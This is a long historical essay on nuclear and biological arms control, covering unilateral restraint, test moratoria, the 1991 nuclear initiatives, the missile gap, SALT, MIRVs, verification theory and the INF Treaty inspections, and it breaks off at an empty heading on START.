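Rose Gottemoeller, a former Energy Department official, argued in *Offense, Defense, and Unilateralism in Strategic Arms Control* (Arms Control Association, 2001) that unilateral steps are most useful at the start of a process, when no rules exist and each side needs to show that it is serious, or when the two sides already have inspections that can cover the new cuts. Some officials in the new Bush administration wanted to replace negotiation altogether with unilateral measures, because these would leave the United States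 free to respond to new threats and use new technology. Russia would have the same freedom, but supporters expected it to be too poor to take advantage.

Not every decision to hold back counts as a reciprocal measure. A 1993 book from Lynne Rienner Publishers includes decisions not to develop or buy a weapon, and concludes that arms control without negotiation matters at least as much as treaties. Bunn and Holloway are stricter and leave out the American decision to stop adding long-range missiles after 1966, because the United States was putting more warheads on each missile and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

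### The first test pause, 1958–1961

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a wide area, and public protests against testing grew in the following years. In March 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a moratorium on testing, a pause that a state can end when it chooses. The Soviet Union had just completed a large series of tests, and Khrushchev reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop. The United States and Britain went ahead with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own that autumn.

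President Eisenhower then offered to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The pause would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The American military opposed the offer. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing for almost three years.

The pause had no written text, so nobody had defined what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments to check whether weapons were one-point safe, meaning that setting off the high explosive at a single point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. Each released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and American officials decided that the experiments did not count as tests. No seismometer outside the United States could have detected them. Governments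 still disagree about whether explosions this small count as tests.

The pause in nuclear testing weakened before it ended in 1961. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Khrushchev announced that Soviet tests would resume, and his government cited the French tests as a justification. The first explosion followed on 1 September. In about two months the Soviet Union set off more than 50 nuclear explosions, including one on 30 October with a yield of about 50 megatons, the largest in history.

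A series of that size must have taken months to prepare, while Soviet diplomats were still discussing a test ban in Geneva. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but was not ready for a major atmospheric series until April 1962. Many American officials concluded that a moratorium favors the side that can prepare in secret. Their criticism was fair, but the pause had stopped large explosions for almost three years without any inspections.

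### Kennedy's offer and the partial ban

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to the idea of banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven visits a year to sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three.

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also called for a treaty banning either all tests or all but underground ones. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and Khrushchev accepted a partial ban, which he had long refused. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August.

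They could move so quickly because the treaty banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect these from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Both countries could still test underground, and they went on to conduct more than a thousand tests there. The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the development of weapons. To reassure the Senate, the administration promised to stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, so that a repeat of 1961 would not catch the country unprepared.

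The success encouraged other measures. In October 1963 the two countries made identical declarations against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which became part of a treaty in 1967. According to Bunn and Holloway, private talks also led both countries to freeze their military budgets and cut actual or planned production of material for bombs. The Soviet Union withdrew about 20,000 troops from Germany and the United States 14,000. Because this cooperation rested on understandings between a few leaders, it ended after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the United States escalated the war in Vietnam.

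### Gorbachev's unanswered pause

In July 1985, nine months after Adelman's paper, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made an offer much like those Adelman had described. The Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would continue the pause if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused. Gorbachev still extended the pause several times, then ended it in February 1987, after the United States had carried out more than twenty tests.

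Administration officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had finished a busy series of tests just before its pause, and they doubted that the United States could verify a complete ban. They also wanted to keep testing to check existing weapons and develop new ones, including a laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might shoot down missiles. Better verification would not have removed this reason for opposing a ban. Adelman had dismissed bans on testing and modernization as futile, arguing that new designs were often smaller, safer and less vulnerable to attack.

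Gorbachev did better with a pause in testing anti-satellite weapons, which he had inherited from an earlier Soviet leader. When he asked for American restraint, the Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. But in 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union kept to its pause. Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995. A legislature can therefore take up a rival's offer after a president has rejected it, at least where the legislature controls the budget.

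The nuclear test pause also had some effect on verification. In July 1986 the Soviet government let scientists working with an American environmental group set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the Soviet and American governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. These measurements helped them agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

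### The pause since the 1990s

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990. ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026) reports that it consisted of eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, set off on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. A year later Mikhail Gorbachev declared a formal one-year moratorium, and President Boris Yeltsin extended it after the Soviet Union broke up.

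In 1992 Congress again responded for the United States, with a law that allowed only a few more tests, to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and banned all testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The military declined to pay for the remaining tests. President Clinton then decided that the stockpile was already safe and reliable, so the test of September 1992 was the last American one. Britain, which used the American test site, also stopped. France and China continued testing until 1996.

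In September 1996 all five signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion. The treaty can't take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth, Russia, ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States, whose Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia also promised not to test unless the United States did.

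The treaty's legal weakness has mattered less than one might expect. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen afterward, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The United States conducted more than half of the world's tests, so it has the most data for computer models of its weapons, and the pause helps preserve that advantage. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports specialists' warning that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up.

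### What the monitoring network can detect

Although the treaty is not in force, the organization preparing for it has built most of its monitoring network. More than 90% of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are ready, according to *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Chernenko's 2026 interview with the organization's head, Robert Floyd. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, while others detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. The rest test air samples for radioactive particles and gases.

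An underground explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake, blocks of rock usually slide past each other. The two produce different mixtures of seismic waves, so analysts can usually tell them apart. But a large chemical explosion looks much like a nuclear one on a seismometer, so radioactive gas leaking from the site may be the only proof available to outsiders that a test was nuclear.

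Russia hosts 32 of the facilities. It completed the last one in December 2023, a month after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna. All 188 countries that signed the treaty can use the results, so they do not have to rely on American or Russian intelligence.

The designers wanted the network to detect any explosion equivalent to at least 1,000 tons of TNT. It can now detect 500 tons anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd (2026), in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, notes that it has detected every test that North Korea has declared. This makes a large secret test very unlikely, which supports the pause because a government that sees no sign of foreign tests has less reason to resume its own as a precaution. However, funding shortages threaten the monitoring effort, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges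 nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

There is a verification gap for explosions below 500 tons. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive but says it will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. For those cases, the treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries practiced such an inspection in Namibia in 2026, but no country has to admit inspectors until the treaty takes effect.

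A country can also hide a larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity, which muffles the shock. When the United States did this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about seventy times weaker than it would have been in solid rock. Such a cavity is expensive and difficult to dig unnoticed, but a test of several hundred tons inside one could look like an explosion of only a few tons.

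### American statements on testing since 2025

In late October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, and routinely does so without a nuclear explosion. Some people therefore thought that Trump meant missile tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon ruled out underground nuclear explosions, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*.

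Other officials later contradicted this. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to testing to match what he described as secret low-yield tests by China and Russia. He ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere and left the timing to Trump (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). In March another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026).

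The accusation against China concerns a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, its old test site. Yeaw said it was almost certainly an explosion, probably muffled by a large cavity. China called the charge an outright lie. Floyd's organization did not detect anything consistent with a nuclear test, although a muffled explosion of this size would be below its 500-ton detection limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no unusual activity in satellite images of the site. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) calls the seismic data inconclusive.

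On-site inspections might settle the matter, but they cannot take place, partly because the United States and China have not ratified the treaty. Yeaw called a ban whose monitors miss small tests a "fig leaf." That is a reasonable criticism of the monitoring network, but the treaty provides for inspections to address this weakness. The Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, proposes that the nuclear powers meanwhile agree on voluntary measures to reassure one another about activity at their old test sites.

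In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* adds that the researchers were studying muffled explosions in particular. This kind of work makes a mutual pause easier to maintain, and a country can do it alone.

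More than a year after Trump's order, the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion. In November 2026 the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov repeated that Russia would respond to an American test with "adequate and proportional" measures. He also thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. Each government has made its restraint conditional on the other's, as in 1958. The danger this time is that the United States may resume testing because of tests that its rivals deny and nobody can confirm.

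### Troop cuts

Cuts in armed forces are harder to reverse than a pause in nuclear testing, which is easy to make because a government can resume tests within months or years. The Soviet Union made the first large cuts. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev reduced the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. He hoped that NATO would respond but did not want foreign inspectors, whom he described as "controllers in our bedrooms." The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda and as a step the Soviet economy had made necessary. Khrushchev's threats to the West over Berlin and his boasts about his missiles during the same period made the cuts less convincing. In 1961 he abandoned the latest round after Kennedy increased American forces.

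Gorbachev tried again on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years and withdraw 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, whatever NATO did. These withdrawals went further than anything NATO had asked for in 14 years of talks. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that, if Gorbachev carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would practically disappear.

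NATO responded with smaller concessions. It gave up a planned short-range nuclear missile and agreed to discuss limits on aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused. A treaty on conventional forces in Europe followed in November 1990, with inspections and exact definitions of each kind of weapon. Bunn and Holloway consider Gorbachev's troop cuts the most productive measure in their survey, even though he attached no conditions to them. But the cuts hurt him politically at home. Soviet generals complained that the United States would not discuss its navy, where its lead was greatest, and many of the conservatives who thought he had given away too much supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

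### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

After the coup failed, the Soviet Union began to fall apart, and American officials worried that a new government or a rebel unit might seize some of its short-range nuclear weapons. These included artillery shells, land mines and warheads for small missiles. The Soviet army had spread them across many republics and controlled them less tightly than its long-range missiles.

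On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles, and remove nuclear weapons from its surface ships. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and store more than 1,000 others, but keep a few hundred bombs for aircraft in Western Europe. Bush asked Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev to take similar steps, but did not make the American cuts conditional on them. He could still have sent the weapons back if the Soviet response had been unsatisfactory.

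Gorbachev replied eight days later with larger cuts. He promised to withdraw short-range weapons from ships and regional outposts to central bases, and to destroy the artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads. American experts expected the withdrawals to involve more than 10,000 weapons. Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992. Together the announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

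By May 1992, seven months after Gorbachev's reply, the last short-range weapons had left the former Soviet republics other than Russia. Strategic Forum (2001), a paper favoring unilateral cuts, compares this approach with the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, which took almost a decade to negotiate, three and a half years to enter into force and seven years to carry out. A treaty on short-range weapons would almost certainly have come too late, because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Bush spoke.

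Bush and Gorbachev both had reasons to make these cuts anyway. With Germany reunited and Soviet troops leaving Eastern Europe, American nuclear shells in Germany had no sensible target within range. Gorbachev wanted the Soviet weapons back under central control as much as Bush did, and his government had already started removing them from some republics. Neither president had to give up a weapon he badly wanted, though the announcements helped each of them overcome resistance at home.

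### Warheads that nobody counted

The initiatives included no inspections or exchange of figures. In 1991, outside estimates of the Soviet short-range stock ranged from about 12,000 to almost 21,700 warheads. The difference was more than twice the number of warheads Bush had promised to withdraw. Without a starting figure, even an accurate count of destroyed warheads would not have shown how many were left.

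The United States later tried to make up for the lack of verification. It helped pay for a secure Russian building to store parts from dismantled warheads, and Yeltsin offered to let the IAEA monitor the material there. By 1998 the negotiators had not agreed on how the monitoring would work. Both countries were reportedly dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, but neither could check the other's total.

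Russia and the United States also carried out their promises differently. Gottemoeller writes that the US Navy, under pressure to save money, almost stopped preparing to use short-range nuclear weapons, while Russian crews continued to train with them. Russian officers explained that their regulations would change only in response to a binding treaty. "Presidents come and go, presidential summit statements come and go," one told her. When crews keep training to handle nuclear weapons, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether their ships carry them.

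In January 2001, American newspapers reported that Russia had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Poland called for international inspections. The State Department replied that the United States inspected nuclear storage sites only under arms control agreements, and no agreement covered these weapons.

Russian officials later said they had cut the short-range stock by three-quarters. Recent American government estimates put the remaining Russian stock at between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States. If these figures are even roughly right, the initiatives removed thousands of weapons that no treaty covered. But the estimates span a range of 1,000 warheads, about five times the size of the American stock. In 2023 Russia announced that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had given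 up its Soviet warheads in the 1990s.

Strategic Forum acknowledges that such uncertainty becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. A few hundred hidden warheads matter little when each side has 10,000, but a great deal when each has 1,000.

### Biological weapons

The United States took a larger risk with biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced them completely and limited American research to defense, such as vaccines. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging other countries from developing a cheap means of mass killing.

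The example seemed to work. In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. Adelman cited the convention in 1984 as a case of unilateral restraint leading to a treaty. But the convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

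Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, called Biopreparat, to develop biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program, and its factories could produce anthrax and smallpox by the ton. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it.

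Western governments learned the size of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its former managers, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans were running a secret program of their own. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly show them otherwise.

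Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped produce an international ban, but neither the decision nor the ban stopped the weapons program in the Soviet Union, the country he most needed to influence. The United States lost little militarily because it had given up weapons it did not think it needed. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s and might have expanded its program whatever Nixon did. But the convention made the program harder to discuss openly and gave other governments false confidence that it had ended.

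### When a rival responds

The table compares the main offers. Its third column concerns what a rival could learn from outside, without inspections.

| Offer | Condition attached | Visible from outside | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1953–61 | None | Partly | None |
| Test pause, 1958 | Yes | Yes, except very small tests | Matched for almost three years |
| American pause in atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Matched; treaty within eight weeks |
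| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | None | No | Treaty, then a secret Soviet buildup |
| Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | US asked to join | Mostly | None |
| Soviet pause in anti-satellite tests, 1983 | Yes | Yes | Congress matched it from 1986 |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | None | Yes | Partly matched |
| Test pause since the early 1990s | Yes | Yes, except very small tests | Matched |
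| American short-range nuclear cuts, 1991 | None | Withdrawals partly; storage no | Matched within eight days |

Attaching a condition helped but did not decide the outcome. Gorbachev's test pause failed even though he made its continuation depend on the United States, and Bush's 1991 offer succeeded without a condition. Whether the rival wanted to keep what it would have to give up mattered more. The Reagan administration still had weapons to test in 1985. By 1991 both armies had little use left for nuclear artillery, and by 1992 Congress saw little reason for more tests. Lamberth and Scharre found the same pattern in their wider survey.

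Whether restraint lasted depended most on whether each side could see what the other was doing. The cases that ended in deception or lasting doubt involved Soviet laboratories and warhead stores, which bears out Schelling's warning about closed buildings. Private communication also helped. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been writing to each other before the 1963 offer, whereas the Eisenhower administration had avoided regular secret talks and put the worst interpretation on Khrushchev's troop cuts.

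Nine cases are too few to separate these influences with confidence, and the end of the Cold War affected three of them at once. Better relations probably made both leaders more willing to offer cuts and to believe each other's promises. Expecting the same response from a rival in the middle of a race would be risky.

Most of the successful measures also led to written agreements, which added definitions and sometimes inspections that the announcements lacked. Even governments that preferred to act alone found such agreements hard to avoid. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its long-range warheads by about two-thirds over ten years, with or without a treaty. Vladimir Putin promised to match the cuts but wanted the commitment in writing, and the two presidents signed a very short treaty the following May.

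## Arms races and inspection from the missile gap to the end of New START

Restraint without a treaty lasted best when each side could see what the other was doing. In the late 1950s the United States could see very little of the Soviet missile program, so it guessed at the program's size and guessed far too high. Satellites later corrected the worst of these errors. From 1972 the two governments based agreements on what satellites could count, and from 1987 they added inspectors to check much of what satellites missed. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

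### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence forecast that Moscow could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 it expected 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. According to the CIA's *History of the Missile Gap* (1970), an internal review, analysts discovered their error only in 1961. They then cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which was still higher than the true number of about four.

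The analysts knew that their evidence was thin. They could follow Soviet test flights from outside the country, which gave them a good idea of the missile's range and accuracy, but they knew little about how many missiles Soviet factories were making or where the army was deploying them. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, called this evidence "fragmentary and equivocal" in a draft briefing of February 1961. He would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some. The analysts assumed that a country able to build such a useful weapon quickly would do so, and Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles. In fact, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few of their bulky first model and wait for a smaller one.

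According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, aerial and satellite photographs did most to correct the estimate. American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August the first successful Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain missile bases. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows that they had found three bases under construction and suspected two others. The Air Force's intelligence chief still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers, partly because he thought its aggressive foreign policy implied a substantial missile force.

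Two days after that estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara drafted his plan for the American force. The United States had 42 intercontinental missiles and 80 shorter-range Polaris missiles on submarines. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended a total of 1,887 by mid-1967, while the Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569. McNamara put the number of Soviet launchers at 25 to 50. He rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack, partly because it might provoke an arms race. But he also wanted factories able to build more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month, in case the Soviet Union built more than expected.

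In December 1962 McNamara privately advised Kennedy to take the stated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it," according to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 Polaris missiles and about 600 long-range bombers. McNamara listed these forces in a San Francisco speech that September and admitted that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

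Supporters of treaties have to accept that the United States settled the question of the missile gap with its own satellite cameras, without Soviet consent. President Johnson praised the satellites to an audience in 1967, saying, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has." *Security and Space Reconnaissance* (1967), a memorandum released by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, says that such remarks compromised security.

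But the episode does not support the national strategy either. McNamara did not plan a small force despite the new knowledge, because he was planning for what the Soviet Union might have in 1967, which photographs could not show. Generals were also pressing him for a force twice as large. The Soviet Union now knew that it was far behind. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and after the crisis the Soviet Union began a huge buildup.

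McNamara described this pattern in his 1967 speech as an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side builds weapons in response to the other's. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary quoted in Arms Control Wonk, thought the Soviet Union kept adding weapons whether the United States was adding them or slowing down. Brown's view fits the next few years better, because the United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and the Soviet Union continued until it had more.

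### Counting launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. While they negotiated, the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. An American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that SALT succeeded where the similar 1964 proposal failed because satellites had by then improved enough to check compliance with a limit.

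President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. The reasoning was that if one side could defend itself, the other would build more missiles to get through. The second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It limited the United States to its existing 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and up to 710 on submarines. The Soviet ceilings were higher, at 1,618 and 950, but the United States had many more bombers, which the freeze did not cover.

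The negotiators chose to count launchers because satellites could count them more reliably than any other part of the force. A missile silo takes many months to dig, and a missile submarine is hard to hide in a shipyard. By late 1959, American analysts had also come to regard launchers as a better measure of strength than total missiles (CIA 1975).

The agreements required no inspectors, but they made spying easier. Under Article V of the freeze, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, each side would check compliance with its own national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The Soviet Union, which had shot down an American spy plane twelve years earlier, had now agreed to leave American spy satellites alone and not to hide its silos from them. A country could launch satellites on its own, but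 it needed an agreement to get that promise from its rival.

SALT also created a standing commission for complaints. In 1973 American satellites photographed what looked like extra Soviet missile silos. Soviet officials explained that these were underground control centers for launching missiles, and the United States eventually accepted this. The Soviet Union complained that the large shelters Americans had put over Minuteman silos during construction work could hide what was underneath, and the United States later made them smaller. Without the commission, analysts on both sides might have assumed the worst, as they had in the 1950s.

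### One launcher, several warheads

The freeze on launchers did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. American engineers had developed the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, which lets one missile drop several warheads on targets far apart. The United States first tested it in 1968 and deployed it in 1970. The table shows how MIRVs changed the American missile force by the late 1970s. It counts each cluster of three small warheads on some Polaris missiles as one warhead, because the cluster could hit only one target.

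| American launchers | Number | Warheads at one each | Warheads after MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman, unconverted | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Minuteman, converted to three warheads | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Titan | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Polaris, unconverted | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Polaris, replaced by Poseidon with about ten warheads | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | **1,710** | **7,274** |

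The United States more than quadrupled its missile warheads without adding a launcher, and broke no promise by doing so.

MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos and has none left, while its victim still has about 20 missiles. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can fire just 20 missiles and aim two warheads at each silo. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the victim keeps about four missiles and the attacker keeps 80. In a crisis, each government would have reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

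In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs with on-site inspections, which it knew Moscow was likely to refuse. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on making and deploying MIRVs but not on testing them, which would have let it catch up with the Americans, who had already tested theirs. A ban on flight tests alone would have been much easier to check, because radars and listening posts could follow the tests. It would have had to come early, because once the missiles were in service, satellites could not count the warheads under their nose cones.

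The United States had little wish to give up its lead in MIRVs. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had reported no sign of a Soviet MIRV program, and *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the American lead at five years. The Soviet Union then put MIRVs on much larger missiles. By the early 1980s it had 308 of the largest type, each carrying up to ten warheads, for a maximum of 3,080. American planners feared that a few hundred such missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force, according to a Defense Department history. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls it the "MIRV-Mistake."

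Later talks tried to repair the omission. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok that each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Because a missile's nose cone hid the number of warheads inside, the SALT II treaty of 1979 added a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on the treaty, though both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

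### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspectors could have counted the warheads, but both superpowers resisted letting them in. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected country. They use this to explain why arms control agreements are rare, even though arms races are expensive and often leave both sides roughly where they started, so both should prefer to agree on the same balance and save the money. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

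Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, which comes from what both sides save by avoiding an arms race. G is how much better off the cheater is with its new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is its expected gain.

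Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, in any unit of value. The expected gain from cheating is then 3. If the other side detects 20% of attempts, the expected loss is 2.8, so the state cheats. If it detects 50%, the expected loss is 5.5, and the agreement holds. Inspections can raise the detection rate, but the inspecting state also learns more about its rival's defenses. If it learns enough, it may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so the rival will refuse to let inspectors in. For some weapons, any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one side would be too dangerous for the other to accept.

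According to Coe and Vaynman, the naval treaties between the world wars avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of something as large as a battleship without inspectors. Talks on limiting armies and aircraft failed because of it. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The problem was more severe in Iraq, which obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service before the 2003 war even though it no longer had banned weapons to hide. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, so the inspectors were a threat to his life. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

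Even battleships were harder to check than this account suggests. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, points out that Germany announced the Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it displaced 41,700, or 19% more. Britain did not learn this until after it had sunk the ship. Britain did at least know that the ship existed, and Coe and Vaynman regard small excesses in tonnage as marginal. Their theory also only partly explains the failure to ban MIRVs. Both sides disliked inspection, but the United States also wanted to keep a weapon that the Soviet Union did not yet have.

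### Inspecting the INF missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO responded by deploying American missiles there from 1983. Neither side could reliably count the other's missiles by satellite, because trucks could move them at night. The United States therefore proposed inspections anytime and anywhere, and the Soviet Union refused.

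When Mikhail Gorbachev's government became more willing to accept inspections, American officials realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. From 1986 they proposed a narrower arrangement, in which each country would station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and a permitted missile that looked like it from the outside, so the Americans designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

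Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. A complete ban was easier to check than a numerical limit, because a single banned missile would be a violation. But the treaty let each side remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and the inspections were to last only until 2001.

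### START and New START

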